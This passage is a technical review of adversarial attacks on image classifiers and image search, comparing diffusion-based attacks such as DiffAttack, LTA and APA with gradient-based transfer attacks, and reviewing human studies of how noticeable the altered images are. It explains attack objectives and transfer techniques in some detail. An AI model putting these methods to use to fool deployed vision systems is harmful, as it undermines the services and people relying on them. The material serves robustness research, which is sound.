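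Attacks that don't use diffusion have gone further against this kind of search. *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack* (2019) alters one image so that its embedding matches that of a different image. A user could then search with a picture of a flower and get the results for a tower, without revealing the tower picture to the search engine. This is easier with continuous embeddings than with hash codes, because no sign function blocks the gradient. *QAIR* (2021) attacked a live service, Bing Visual Search, with up to 200 queries per image. Researchers have tested HUANG and DiffHash only on hashing models they trained themselves.

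## How well diffusion attacks transfer compared with gradient-based attacks

In 2023, DiffAttack fooled unseen classifiers slightly more often on average than the gradient-based attacks in the same tests, and its images had a much better FID. Gradient-based attacks have since improved, and the best now transfer about twice as well as DiffAttack. Newer diffusion attacks are also stronger, but most papers compare a new attack of one type with older attacks of the other.

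### DiffAttack and the attacks of its time

Chen and colleagues used each of nine surrogate models to make adversarial examples from 1,000 photographs, then tested each set on ten other classifiers. The table gives the mean residual accuracy of those ten in percent, so lower values mean better transfer. The rival in each row is the gradient-based attack that did best with that surrogate. S²I-FGSM randomly alters the image's frequency spectrum before computing each gradient, and PI-FGSM passes any change beyond a pixel's budget to neighbouring pixels.

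| Surrogate | DiffAttack | Best gradient-based rival | DiffAttack FID | Rival FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 38.2 | 49.0 (S²I-FGSM) | 63.9 | 82.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 40.5 | 49.9 (MI-FGSM) | 62.9 | 76.4 |
| Swin-B | 38.8 | 40.6 (PI-FGSM) | 65.5 | 89.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 39.2 | 40.9 (S²I-FGSM) | 62.6 | 79.8 |
| Mixer-B | 46.8 | 47.3 (PI-FGSM) | 64.2 | 85.5 |
| ViT-B | 32.2 | 32.4 (S²I-FGSM) | 66.4 | 70.2 |
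| ConvNeXt | 22.2 | 20.5 (S²I-FGSM) | 73.3 | 99.4 |
| DeiT-B | 31.2 | 25.7 (S²I-FGSM) | 67.6 | 75.8 |
| Inception-v3 | 65.4 | 58.4 (PI-FGSM) | 62.3 | 92.5 |

DiffAttack transfers best with six of the nine surrogates, but four of those leads are smaller than 2 points. Its FID is better in every row. The choice of surrogate affects transfer far more than the choice of attack. Switching the surrogate from Inception-v3 to ConvNeXt lowers accuracy under DiffAttack by 43 points, while the largest gap between DiffAttack and its best rival is 11 points.

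Behind the averages, which attack transferred better depended on the type of target model. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, S²I-FGSM reduced mean accuracy on three older convolutional networks (VGG-19, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) to 11.5%, compared with 26.1% for DiffAttack. DiffAttack did better on the four transformers, where mean accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 60.2% for S²I-FGSM. DiffAttack's advantage is therefore in transferring between network families, and a test with more convolutional targets would have ranked it lower.

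Results are similarly mixed on two narrower datasets, one of bird species and one of car models. DiffAttack beat all the gradient-based attacks with two of the three surrogates on each dataset. With the third, SENet154, it did much worse than PI-FGSM on birds, leaving accuracy at 52.6% compared with 31.8%.

These tests used S²I-FGSM without momentum, although the two are easy to combine. Chen and colleagues combined them in a separate experiment with VGG-19 as the surrogate.

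| Attack | Mean residual accuracy (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| S²I-FGSM | 49.0 | 82.9 |
| S²I-FGSM with momentum | 31.4 | 100.0 |
| The same, with random resizing | 26.2 | 104.5 |
| DiffAttack | 38.2 | 63.9 |
| DiffAttack without structural controls | 25.5 | 96.2 |

Adding momentum to the competing attack is enough to turn DiffAttack's 11-point lead into a 7-point deficit. An attacker has no reason to use only one technique, though Chen and colleagues consider it unfair to compare one attack with a combination of several. They also point out, more convincingly, that DiffAttack transfers about as well as the best combined attacks if it drops its structural controls and distorts the image about as much as they do. On this evidence, using a diffusion model in 2023 made adversarial images look better at a given level of transfer but did not raise the level of transfer overall.

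DiffAttack improved more clearly on earlier unrestricted attacks. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, NCF, which recolours parts of the photograph, reduced accuracy only to 59.7% and had a worse FID than DiffAttack.

### Later diffusion attacks

Chen and colleagues' November 2026 query-attack paper compares five diffusion attacks in the transfer setting. Its table averages residual accuracy over eleven target models and the surrogates used against each. For unaltered photographs, accuracy is 89.4% and FID is 57.8.

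| Attack | Mean residual accuracy (%) | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| S²I-FGSM | 41.9 | 77.2 | 0.153 |
| DiffAttack | 39.4 | 65.4 | 0.143 |
| ACA | 38.6 | 64.8 | 0.386 |
| NatADiff | 34.3 | 66.1 | – |
| APA, skip gradient | 28.0 | 65.2 | 0.250 |
| APA, checkpointing | 17.7 | 72.0 | 0.220 |

The accuracies in the first two rows, for DiffAttack and S²I-FGSM, are averages of the figures for each target in the 2023 paper, so they are not new evidence. With ResNet-50 as the target, for example, DiffAttack's eight figures from 2023 average 37.5%, the same as the 2026 figure. The LPIPS for S²I-FGSM is also an average of the 2023 values. DiffAttack's 2.5-point lead over S²I-FGSM therefore comes from the 2023 experiment, in which S²I-FGSM had no momentum.

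APA is the real improvement, as its checkpointed version leaves target models with less than half the accuracy that DiffAttack does. This result agrees with APA's own paper. The table implies success rates of 82% with checkpointing and 72% with the skip gradient over several surrogates, while Jiang and colleagues found 88% and 75% with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate.

Some of that improvement comes from changing the photograph more. The skip-gradient version of APA has almost the same FID as DiffAttack, but its LPIPS is much higher. ACA has the best FID in the table and by far the worst LPIPS, because it produces natural-looking pictures that differ considerably from the original. TRAIL had a similar trade-off between success and similarity.

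IDATA allows a fairer comparison with DiffAttack because its LPIPS of 0.138 is close to DiffAttack's. IDATA's mean success rate was 65.0%. In the 2023 tests with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DiffAttack's residual accuracy was 39.2%, which corresponds to a success rate of about 61%. The target models differ, so the comparison is rough, but progress seems slower when new attacks may not change the image more than earlier ones.

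NatADiff's results are unusually uniform. Accuracy is between 30% and 38% on all eleven targets, compared with between 28% and 57% under S²I-FGSM. The shared shortcuts that NatADiff is meant to exploit would produce this pattern, but so would drift. The table also has no result for unattacked Stable Diffusion images. Some of these would be hard to recognise anyway, so 89.4% is not the right baseline for NatADiff.

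### How far the baselines have moved

The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests more than a hundred transfer attacks, including DiffAttack, under common settings. The adversarial examples are generated on ResNet-50 unless stated otherwise, and pixel attacks have a budget of 16/255. The published average covers thirteen models: the surrogate itself, five models with defences, and seven undefended models that the attacks had not seen. DiffAttack's average of 48.2% includes its 92.3% success on ResNet-50. The table therefore also gives the mean for the seven unseen, undefended models. All figures are success rates in percent, so higher values now mean a stronger attack.

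| Attack | ViT | Mean of seven unseen models | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 14.5 | 34.3 | 38.3 |
| DiffAttack | 30.7 | 45.2 | 48.2 |
| VMI-FGSM | 31.9 | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| SSM (S²I-FGSM with momentum) | 50.7 | 75.6 | 68.7 |
| PGN | 50.1 | 75.7 | 70.6 |
| MEF | 68.4 | 86.7 | 77.5 |
| OPS | 90.6 | 96.5 | 91.2 |

DiffAttack beats MI-FGSM, mostly on transformers, but loses to every method below it in the table. The spectrum method trailed DiffAttack in the 2023 paper, but with momentum it leads by 30 points. OPS fools the vision transformer with nine images in ten, even though its surrogate is a convolutional network. DiffAttack therefore no longer has an advantage in transferring between families of networks, at least at this budget.

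The benchmark does not measure the appearance of the images, which is DiffAttack's main strength. An attack that uses the full 16/255 budget may leave visible noise. The best pixel attacks transfer better in this benchmark, but they might not if their images had to look as good as DiffAttack's.

Wang and colleagues use "gradient-based" only for attacks that change how the gradient is computed, and they list OPS under input transformations. OPS is still gradient-based in the usual, wider sense, because it changes pixels along a loss gradient within a fixed perturbation budget.

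### Flat optima

PGN and MEF search for an adversarial example whose neighbours are also adversarial. The usual argument is that two classifiers have similar loss surfaces with peaks in slightly different places, so an image on a sharp peak of the surrogate's loss may lie beside the target model's peak, where the loss is low. An image on a broad plateau of high loss is more likely to remain adversarial on both.

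PGN penalises the length of the gradient, because the gradient is small wherever the loss is flat:

maximise J(x′, y) − λ · ‖∇J(x′, y)‖

The gradient of the penalty involves the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which would have about 23 billion entries for a 224 × 224 colour image. PGN avoids computing it by comparing gradients at two nearby points. Let u be the gradient scaled to length 1 and δ a small distance. The direction of the update is then approximately

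(1 − b) · ∇J(x′) + b · ∇J(x′ − δu), where b = λ/δ

The attack mixes the gradient at the current image with the gradient at a slightly less adversarial one. If a pixel's gradient is +1 at the current image and −3 at the less adversarial one, b = 0.5 gives a mixed gradient of −1, so the attack moves the pixel in the opposite direction from I-FGSM.

MEF applies the idea to the worst case. It searches for the image whose least adversarial neighbour has the highest loss:

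maximise over x′ the minimum of J(x′ + v, y) over small changes v

If one candidate has a loss of 8 that falls to 1 after a small change, and another has a loss of 6 that never falls below 5 nearby, an ordinary attack selects the first and MEF selects the second. To reduce computation, MEF samples neighbours instead of searching all of them, and reuses gradients from the outer problem to solve the inner one.

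Flatness cannot be the whole explanation. GNP, another attack in the benchmark, penalises the gradient's length using much the same approximation, but fools the seven unseen models only 42.7% of the time, compared with 75.7% for PGN. Wang and colleagues also credit averaging gradients over several points around the image, a technique many of the stronger attacks use.

### Random changes to the input and the model

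OPS applies random transformations to the surrogate and random perturbations to the image. In simplified form, it solves

maximise the average of J(f(T(x′ + ξ)), y) over random T and ξ

where T is a transformation and ξ is a small random change to the pixels. A classifier with a transformation in front of it behaves like a slightly different classifier, so each new T gives the attacker another surrogate without any training. The random ξ tests the image's neighbours, as the flatness attacks do.

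Averaging helps because it preserves what the gradients have in common. Suppose each gradient has a part of size 1 that all versions of the model share, and a part of size 5 that varies independently between versions. A single gradient mostly reflects the second part. In an average of 100 gradients, the shared part still has size 1, while the other shrinks to about 5/√100 = 0.5.

OPS works better than adding a few real surrogates. In the benchmark, a basic attack on four convolutional networks at once fooled the four transformers 54.4% of the time on average, while OPS reached 94.8% with ResNet-50 alone. The disadvantage is that OPS computes many gradients per step. Wang and colleagues recommend that papers report how much computation attacks require, but their own tables compare only success rates.

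### Latent Transfer Attack

The attack in *Latent Transfer Attack*, from March 2026, uses Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder but not its denoiser. Starting from the photograph's latent z₀, the attack, LTA, searches for a nearby latent z whose decoded image D(z) fools the surrogate. It minimises

−(average of J(f(T(D(z))), y) over random T) + λ · (average excess over the pixel budget)

The procedure has four parts:

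- At each of 150 steps, LTA decodes the latent and makes four versions of the image with random resizing, interpolation and cropping. The decoder works at 256 × 256 pixels and most classifiers at 224 × 224, so the attack has to survive a change of size.
- The first term of the loss pushes all four versions away from the true class.
- The second term penalises pixel changes above 16/255. A pixel within the budget adds nothing to it.
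- Every ten steps, LTA blurs the difference z − z₀ slightly, which removes small artefacts that build up in the latent.

The tests used three surrogates. The published averages again include the surrogate, so the table gives the mean success rate (%) on the other eight undefended models. The best pixel attack is BFA for ResNet-50, P2FA for ResNet-152 and ILPD for VGG-16. All three attacks disturb the surrogate's internal features instead of only its final output.

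| Surrogate | DiffAttack | Best pixel attack | LTA | DiffAttack LPIPS | LTA LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45.9 | 82.2 | 88.7 | 0.124 | 0.235 |
| ResNet-152 | 56.1 | 89.4 | 91.5 | 0.131 | 0.238 |
| VGG-16 | 61.8 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 0.145 | 0.320 |

LTA transfers far better than DiffAttack, but it changes the image about twice as much, as measured by LPIPS. Its lead over pixel attacks is largest on transformers. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it fooled ViT-B 71.3% of the time, compared with 49.5% for BFA and 29.4% for DiffAttack.

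LTA exceeds its budget for pixel changes, unlike the pixel attacks. If no pixel value changes by more than 16/255, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, a logarithmic measure of pixel error where higher means less error) must be at least 24.05 decibels. LTA averages 22.26 decibels with ResNet-50 and 18.75 with VGG-16, which correspond to typical changes of about 20/255 and 29/255, both above the 16/255 limit.

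The penalty is too weak to prevent this. If a tenth of the pixel values exceed the budget by 0.05, the average excess is 0.005, so the penalty is only 0.05 at the standard weight of λ = 10. Lowering the true class's probability from 1% to 0.9% raises the cross-entropy by 0.105, which more than offsets the penalty. The budget hardly mattered in the paper's own test, where the success rate stayed between 89.5% and 89.9% as the nominal limit rose from 4/255 to 32/255.

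The paper calls LTA's transferability state of the art, but its comparison leaves out MEF and OPS. A rough comparison is possible with the February benchmark, which shares seven target architectures with the paper. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the two sources report similar averages on these seven models for BFA (80.5% and 80.7%) and DiffAttack (45.2% in both). LTA averages 87.6%, about the same as MEF's 86.7% and well below OPS's 96.5%, even though MEF and OPS stay within the pixel budget.

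### Testing the explanations

Papers on diffusion and latent attacks offer three main reasons why their images should transfer.

#### Low-frequency changes

*Latent Transfer Attack* (LTA) attributes its transfer results to smooth, broad changes, which different architectures should process more similarly than fine noise. In a Fourier analysis of 100 images, LTA's changes were more concentrated in low frequencies than those of the other attacks. This shows that low-frequency changes accompany the transfer results, but not that they cause them.

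Making the changes smoother, however, reduced success in several experiments. Blurring the latent difference cut LTA's average success from 96.8% to 82.0% when the other additions were off, and stronger blurring reduced it further. Restricting IDATA to low frequencies also lowered its success by about 2 points. In the February benchmark, TIM, which blurs the gradient before each step, fooled the seven unseen models 31.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for plain MI-FGSM. Blurring also makes the changes smaller, so these tests don't rule out a benefit from low frequencies at a fixed size. They do show that smoothness alone is not enough to improve transfer. The results better fit a more modest claim, that an attacker can make smooth changes larger because they are less conspicuous.

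#### An implicit second surrogate

DiffAttack's own ablation gave little support to the idea that the diffusion model serves as a second surrogate. LTA is further evidence against it, because it transfers better than DiffAttack even though it uses no prompt, attention maps or denoiser and so has no second recogniser to fool.

A real second classifier helped DiffAttack much more. Chen and colleagues also ran S²I-FGSM on the same pairs of surrogate classifiers. With VGG-19 and ResNet-50, DiffAttack reduced accuracy to 27.1% and S²I-FGSM to 38.0%. With ResNet-50 and ViT-B, both attacks reduced it to about 24%. The diffusion model may help less when the surrogates include both a convolutional network and a transformer, although DiffAttack still reduced accuracy by 7 points more than S²I-FGSM with VGG-19 and Swin-B.

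#### Survival of denoising

Changes that survive denoising should transfer better if they are less specific to the surrogate. The best evidence is DiffAttack's ablation, which compares attacks with and without the diffusion model, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Adding the diffusion model lowered mean accuracy only from 59.9% to 59.1% on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNet-v2, but from 80.8% to 69.7% on ConvNeXt, the transformers and the Mixers. The diffusion model thus helps almost exclusively against the architectures that differ most from the surrogate.

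LTA has the same strength without any denoising, so the autoencoder could cause much of this effect. Encoding and decoding alone do not fool classifiers, since images that passed through the autoencoder without an attack were misclassified 10.2% of the time, about what one would expect from ordinary errors. But the decoder limits which changes the attack can make, which may steer it away from patterns that affect only one network.

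#### Larger changes

A simpler explanation is that these attacks change the image more. In the *Latent Transfer Attack* tests with ResNet-50, DiffAttack's PSNR corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 17/255, compared with 11/255 or 12/255 for P2FA and BFA. Some of DiffAttack's change is harmless reconstruction error, because the autoencoder alone alters pixels by about 13/255. The size of the change could explain a good part of the difference between latent attacks, since LTA and APA both change the photograph more than DiffAttack and transfer better. It can't explain why DiffAttack transfers less well than P2FA, even though it changes the image more.

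### Targeted transfer

Making an unseen model choose a particular wrong label is much harder than causing any error, and DiffAttack almost never succeeds at it. Chen and colleagues adapted DiffAttack for this task by removing the transfer loss and targeting a fixed label for each photograph. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the attack succeeded 61.4% of the time on VGG-19 and 0.1% of the time on the ten other models. The pixel attacks also rarely transferred, succeeding between 0.1% and 0.6% of the time.

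Raising DiffAttack's learning rate tenfold increased success to 99.8% on the surrogate and 3.7% on the other models. At that rate, each number in the latent can move by about 3 over the 30 iterations instead of 0.3. FID rose to 147.2, so the images were badly damaged. Chen and colleagues doubt that the gain means much.

Chen and colleagues concluded that all the attacks perform poorly on this task, but they ran their pixel attacks for only ten steps. Wang and colleagues ran the targeted attacks in the February benchmark for 300 steps and found much higher success rates. The table gives the mean success rate, in percent, for the seven undefended models other than ResNet-50.

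| Targeted attack | How it improves transfer | Mean success |
|---|---|---|
| L2T | Learns which image transformations to combine at each step | 77.6 |
| M3D | Trains a generator against two classifiers and reduces their disagreement | 61.9 |
| Everywhere | Works on many small regions of the image at once | 54.0 |
| OPS | Random changes to the image and the surrogate | 23.7 |

The benchmark's text names Everywhere as the best attack of its kind, but L2T, which was not designed for targeted attacks, scores higher in the same table. OPS drops from first place in the untargeted tests to last place in the targeted ones, so good untargeted transfer does not guarantee good targeted transfer. The benchmark includes no targeted diffusion attack, so the 0.1% and 3.7% from 2023 remain the main evidence. Both are far below what pixel attacks now achieve.

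### Why many comparisons are unfair

Weak baselines are the most common problem, both in work on diffusion models and elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that several gradient-based attacks published after VMI-FGSM transfer less well than it does. In their benchmark, VMI-FGSM averages 52.7%, while the later AdaMSI-FGM averages 39.9%. Among diffusion papers, the November 2026 comparison still uses S²I-FGSM without momentum to represent pixel attacks. APA's large lead over that baseline is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against MEF or OPS.

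Changing the perturbation budget can reverse how two attacks rank. In the DiffAttack paper, CDA, an attack that trains a generator, reduced accuracy to 58.8%, while DiffAttack reduced it to 38.2%. Chen and colleagues limited CDA's changes to 10/255 because they found that 16/255 distorted the images badly. In the February benchmark, CDA had a budget of 16/255 and fooled the seven unseen models 76.7% of the time, compared with 45.2% for DiffAttack. The two papers also used different models, so the budget may not explain the whole reversal.

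Success rates depend on which models are used. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DiffAttack fooled MobileNet-v2 77.1% of the time in its own paper and 51.3% in the benchmark. MI-FGSM's rate fell by almost the same amount, from 79.8% to 53.4%, so the drop probably reflects differences in the models rather than a failed replication of DiffAttack. Wang and colleagues point out that newer public ResNet weights were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust, and they recommend using them. An older paper may therefore report a higher success rate than a newer one even if its attack is no stronger.

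Results from a single surrogate can also be misleading. DiffAttack clearly leads with VGG-19 and clearly trails with Inception-v3, so a paper that tested only one of them could reach a different conclusion depending on which it chose. Most of the benchmark's results use only ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and the 2023 attacks performed almost equally well with it. Wang and colleagues also advise against directly comparing attacks from different categories, because many can be combined. For instance, an attacker could use MEF's search for flat optima in a diffusion model's latent space.

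The attacks also differ in computing time, which success rates don't measure. On the same graphics card, DiffAttack took 68 seconds per image, LTA 38 seconds and BFA about 2 seconds. An attacker could run BFA about 30 times, with different settings or surrogates, in the time DiffAttack takes to run once.

The fairest test would use the same surrogates and target models for every attack, save the images as ordinary files, and adjust each attack's strength until all the images look equally close to the originals. Pan and colleagues did part of this for IDATA by capping LPIPS. Reducing the pixel budgets of OPS and MEF until they match the LPIPS of DiffAttack or APA would show whether diffusion models still improve transfer when the visible change is the same.

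## Whether people notice the changes

An attack with no limit on pixel changes still has to keep the image natural and its content recognisable, and only people can judge whether it does. Many papers on such attacks rely on automatic scores instead, and most of the human studies are small. *SCOOTER*, published in July 2025 and since revised, reports a much larger study. Its participants could distinguish real photographs from the images made by each of the six attacks tested, three of which were based on diffusion.

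### Three conditions

The team first defined what an attack must achieve. Let x be a photograph with exactly one correct label, which the target model f gives it. Let h(x) be the label that most people would choose, and R(x) their rating of how modified the image looks. An altered version x′, made by a method that no pixel budget defines, is an unrestricted adversarial example if

1. h(x′) = h(x)
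2. f(x′) ≠ h(x′)
3. |mean R(x′) − mean R(x)| ≤ Δ

where Δ is a small tolerance.

Suppose the photograph shows a tiger. If the attack turns it into a leopard and the model labels it "sofa", the model is wrong, but the image fails condition 1 because people no longer see a tiger. If the attack darkens the tiger slightly and the model still labels it "tiger", the image fails condition 2. A purple tiger that the model labels "sofa" meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because anyone can see the edit. Drift towards the wrong class breaks the first two conditions together, since people and the model then both assign the new label.

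The team also removed photographs with more than one correct label from its test set. ImageNet has classes for both "alp" and "ski", for example, so a model that switches between them on a picture of a ski slope has not made an error.

Condition 3 compares the altered image with the collection the original came from, not with an ideal photograph. Many ImageNet pictures are old, small and badly lit, so an adversarial example can look equally poor and still meet the condition. The definition leaves out images generated from scratch, such as those from AdvDiff and NatADiff, because they have no original to compare with.

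### A study with 346 participants

The team recruited participants online and required them to pass a colour-blindness test, pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs, and pass at least five of six attention checks hidden among the images. Of 599 people invited, 346 provided valid answers.

Each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 successful adversarial examples from one attack, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). This gave 34,600 ratings. The photographs came from 2,966 ImageNet pictures that the target model classified correctly and that showed no visible editing.

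The target model was a ResNet-50 trained to resist pixel changes of up to 4/255. Faint noise rarely fools such a model, so an attack has to make larger changes than it would against an ordinary classifier.

To test whether people notice an attack, the team used an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the average ratings of real and altered images differ by more than 0.2. An attack passes only if the data rule out a gap that large in either direction. An ordinary significance test would be unsuitable because it starts by assuming there is no difference, and may fail to find one because there were too few participants.

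The team used simulations to choose both the tolerance of 0.2 and the number of participants. After studying the three colour-based attacks, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each study. The groups' average ratings had a standard deviation of less than 0.04. In the most variable study, the overall average for real photographs was 0.92. The simulated groups' averages ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, so a tolerance of 0.2 covers the largest deviation.

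The simulation understates the true variation, because groups of 50 drawn from only 61 or 74 people overlap heavily. The tolerance is also based on how much ratings fluctuate rather than on how large a difference an attacker could accept. Neither problem affects the outcome, because no attack came close to passing.

### How people rated the six attacks

The table gives the average ratings. AdvPP is the team's name for Zhang and colleagues' attack, which fine-tunes a diffusion model on the photograph.

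| Attack | Type | Altered images | Real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | Colour | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | Colour | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Colour | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

Even the smallest gap is more than five times the tolerance. Zhang and colleagues had described their changes as hard for people to detect, and the title of the DiffAttack paper calls that attack imperceptible. Diffusion-based attacks are also not always harder to notice than older ones. Participants found SemanticAdv, a 2018 method that only shifts an image's hue and saturation, less conspicuous than DiffAttack.

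The real photographs came from the same set in every study, but participants trusted them less when the altered images were subtler. The gap between the ratings of real and altered images is therefore a better measure than the rating of the altered images alone. Participants also took longer in the AdvPP study, at 8.3 seconds per image compared with 6.6 for DiffAttack.

*SCOOTER* also describes the typical flaws. DiffAttack mostly alters edges in the background, and often leaves textures unnaturally smooth or distorts written text. AdvPP sharpens edges and deforms background objects. ACA effectively produces new pictures, with an abstract-looking main object and little background detail.

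AdvPP's result was good, but it fooled the target model on only 8% of the photographs, which left 241 images to rate. A small change may have been enough for these photographs, so its result might be worse if the attack had to succeed more often.

Image size could have exaggerated some of the gaps. The real photographs kept their original dimensions, while DiffAttack worked at 224 × 224 pixels and AdvPP at 256 × 256. If participants saw the images at those sizes, low resolution alone may have been enough for them to spot some of the adversarial images.

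The participants were also young (the median age was 29), and South Africans were over-represented. But the gap was well above the tolerance in both sexes and all age groups, so a different mix of people would probably not have changed the conclusion.

In a seventh study, 50 more participants rated images from GA-DMI-FSA, a transfer attack that does not use a diffusion model. The attack fooled the target model on only 3.6% of the photographs, but the rating gap was 1.01, slightly smaller than AdvPP's. It also failed the equivalence test.

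### Looking natural and keeping the content

Participants rated how modified each image looked but did not name what it showed, so the study tests condition 3, not condition 1. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* comes closer to testing condition 1 with a small study in which five annotators judged whether each image still showed the same item as the original. They agreed for 80% of images from the diffusion attack by Zhang and colleagues, 76% from DiffAttack, 28% from ACA and 19% from NCF.

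This question is stricter than condition 1. The originals showed particular dogs, toys and household objects, and a recoloured backpack may no longer be the same object even though the label "backpack" still applies. The low scores for ACA and NCF therefore don't prove that people would have changed the label.

ACA and DiffAttack nevertheless rank in opposite orders in the two studies. ACA's images look less edited, but DiffAttack's are more faithful to the original, a trade-off that a single "naturalness" score would hide. This difference is consistent with the much larger amount of noise that ACA adds to the photograph.

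### GPT-4o as a screen

A full human study costs about £215 per attack, so *SCOOTER* tested whether GPT-4o, a multimodal model from 2024, could replace the participants. GPT-4o received much the same instructions as they did and rated each image separately. Rating all 2,966 photographs this way costs about $4.90.

GPT-4o gave 95.8% of the real photographs a positive rating, on the "real" side of the scale. It gave a negative rating to at least 89% of the images from each colour-based attack, 88.7% from DiffAttack, 61.4% from ACA and 29.5% from AdvPP. Its average rating for AdvPP was +0.50, while the average from people was −0.52.

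If GPT-4o flags most of an attack's images, people will probably notice the changes too. But an attacker still needs a human study when GPT-4o passes the images, because it missed most of the subtle changes that people detected. A newer model might do better.

### Fooling people and fooling several models

Images that fool many models might look worse because they contain larger changes. To check this, the team ran the adversarial examples through four ordinary classifiers, a ResNet-50 and three transformers, and counted how many each image fooled. For each attack, they then computed the rank correlation between this count and the image's average human rating. A value of 1 would mean that the images that fooled the most models also looked the most real, and 0 would mean no relation.

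The correlations ranged from −0.16, for DiffAttack, to 0.08. DiffAttack images that fooled more models therefore looked very slightly more modified. On this evidence, fooling people and fooling several models are largely separate goals, and readers can infer almost nothing about how an image looks from a high transfer rate.

Noisy ratings may hide part of the relation. DiffAttack images averaged only about two ratings each, which is too few to measure their appearance well. But AdvPP had about ten ratings per image and a correlation of −0.06, which suggests that noise isn't the main reason the correlation is weak.

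The finding also applies only to images made by one attack with fixed settings. Increasing an attack's strength does make its images look worse. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, more optimisation steps raised the success rate on other models and steadily worsened the image scores. *SCOOTER* reports that success against the target model is also unrelated to appearance, but its results suggest a trade-off. NCF fooled the target model most often and had the largest rating gap, while AdvPP fooled it least often and had the smallest. Across all six attacks, the rank correlation between success and rating gap is 0.71, though six attacks are too few to establish a trend.

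### Less noticeable than pixel noise

*Latent Transfer Attack* reports a small study that at first seems more favourable to diffusion. Eight participants viewed images one at a time and judged whether each was original or modified. The set contained 50 clean photographs and 50 adversarial examples from each of four attacks, which included two pixel attacks, P2FA and GI-FGSM, and the paper's own latent attack, LTA.

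| Images | Judged original (%) | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 91.5 | – | – | – |
| DiffAttack | 57.0 | 0.757 | 0.124 | 49.0 |
| GI-FGSM | 19.2 | 0.718 | 0.323 | 95.8 |
| LTA | 19.0 | 0.742 | 0.235 | 96.9 |
| P2FA | 11.5 | 0.765 | 0.232 | 121.1 |

(The last three columns are for images made on ResNet-50. The paper does not name the surrogate for the images that participants saw.)

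People judged 57.0% of DiffAttack's images to be original, three to five times the rate for the pixel attacks. If they could not notice the attack, the figure would be about 91.5%, the rate for the clean photographs. That is a better comparison than the 50% the paper gives as the level of chance, which makes 57.0% look like a success.

At these rates, a participant who saw equal numbers of clean and DiffAttack images would be correct on 91.5% of the clean images and 43.0% of the DiffAttack images, or about 67% overall. The same calculation gives 90% for P2FA, and guessing would give 50%. DiffAttack is therefore much less noticeable than P2FA, a strong pixel attack, but people can still detect it more often than by guessing.

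The larger study, *SCOOTER*, does not contradict this, because none of its six main attacks had a pixel budget. DiffAttack did look worse in that study, with a gap of more than half the length of the scale. One reason may be that *SCOOTER* used a robust target model, whereas the attacks in *Latent Transfer Attack* used ordinary surrogates. DiffAttack's images may also have looked better to the eight participants in *Latent Transfer Attack* because they saw them alongside noisier ones, whereas *SCOOTER* participants saw only one attack each and had just practised spotting edits. With only eight people, the exact percentages in *Latent Transfer Attack* are also uncertain.

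Neither study included photographs that had passed through the diffusion model's encoder and decoder without an attack, so some of what people noticed may have been ordinary reconstruction error. Both studies also asked participants to look for edits, and someone scrolling past a picture would probably notice fewer.

### What SSIM and LPIPS miss

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images in small windows. For windows with means m₁ and m₂, variances v₁ and v₂, and covariance v₁₂, it is

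SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + a)(2v₁₂ + b) / ((m₁² + m₂² + a)(v₁ + v₂ + b))

where a and b are small constants. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

The covariance makes SSIM sensitive to position. If fine stripes alternate between pixel values of 100 and 140, moving them sideways by one pixel leaves the means at 120 and the variances at 400 but changes the covariance from 400 to −400. With the usual constants, SSIM falls from 1 to about −0.86, although the stripes look the same. SSIM can also stay high despite a visible change, because it averages the scores of all windows. If an attack garbles the text on a sign that fills 2% of the windows, and those windows score 0 while the rest score 1, the image still scores 0.98.

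In the eight-person study, P2FA scored slightly better than DiffAttack on SSIM, even though people judged DiffAttack's images to be original five times as often. Scores based on the size of the pixel changes also wrongly favor P2FA. Its changes are smaller, but people notice them because they look like noise.

LPIPS correctly ranked DiffAttack first, but DiffAttack's LPIPS score is barely different from that of images with no attack. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, photographs that had only passed through the encoder and decoder scored 0.118, against 0.124 for DiffAttack.

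Both scores also measure the distance from an original that viewers usually don't see. A plausible recolouring can be further from the original than a small distortion in a face and still look more natural. ACA's LPIPS is much higher than DiffAttack's, yet people thought ACA's images looked less edited. LPIPS agrees better with annotators' judgements of whether the image showed the same item.

*SCOOTER* compared 15 automated image-quality scores, including SSIM and LPIPS, with human ratings of individual images. A newer score called TOPIQ agreed best with the human ratings on all three diffusion attacks, but its rank correlations were only 0.27 for DiffAttack, 0.14 for ACA and 0.10 for AdvPP.

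### What FID misses

FID ranked the four attacks in the eight-person study in the same order as the participants did, so it has some use for comparing attacks. But it compares only the mean and covariance of image features, which can be the same for two very different sets of images. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, started from random noise and optimised 512 images to match only these two statistics of a set of ImageNet photographs. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, lower (better) than the 58.6 for 512 real photographs outside the reference set.

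FID also depends heavily on the number of images. In another of Chen's tests, two sets of real images had an FID of 24.3 with 2,000 images each and 1.99 with 25,000. According to *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021), the error from using a limited number of images also depends on the generator, so using equal numbers of images does not fully remove it.

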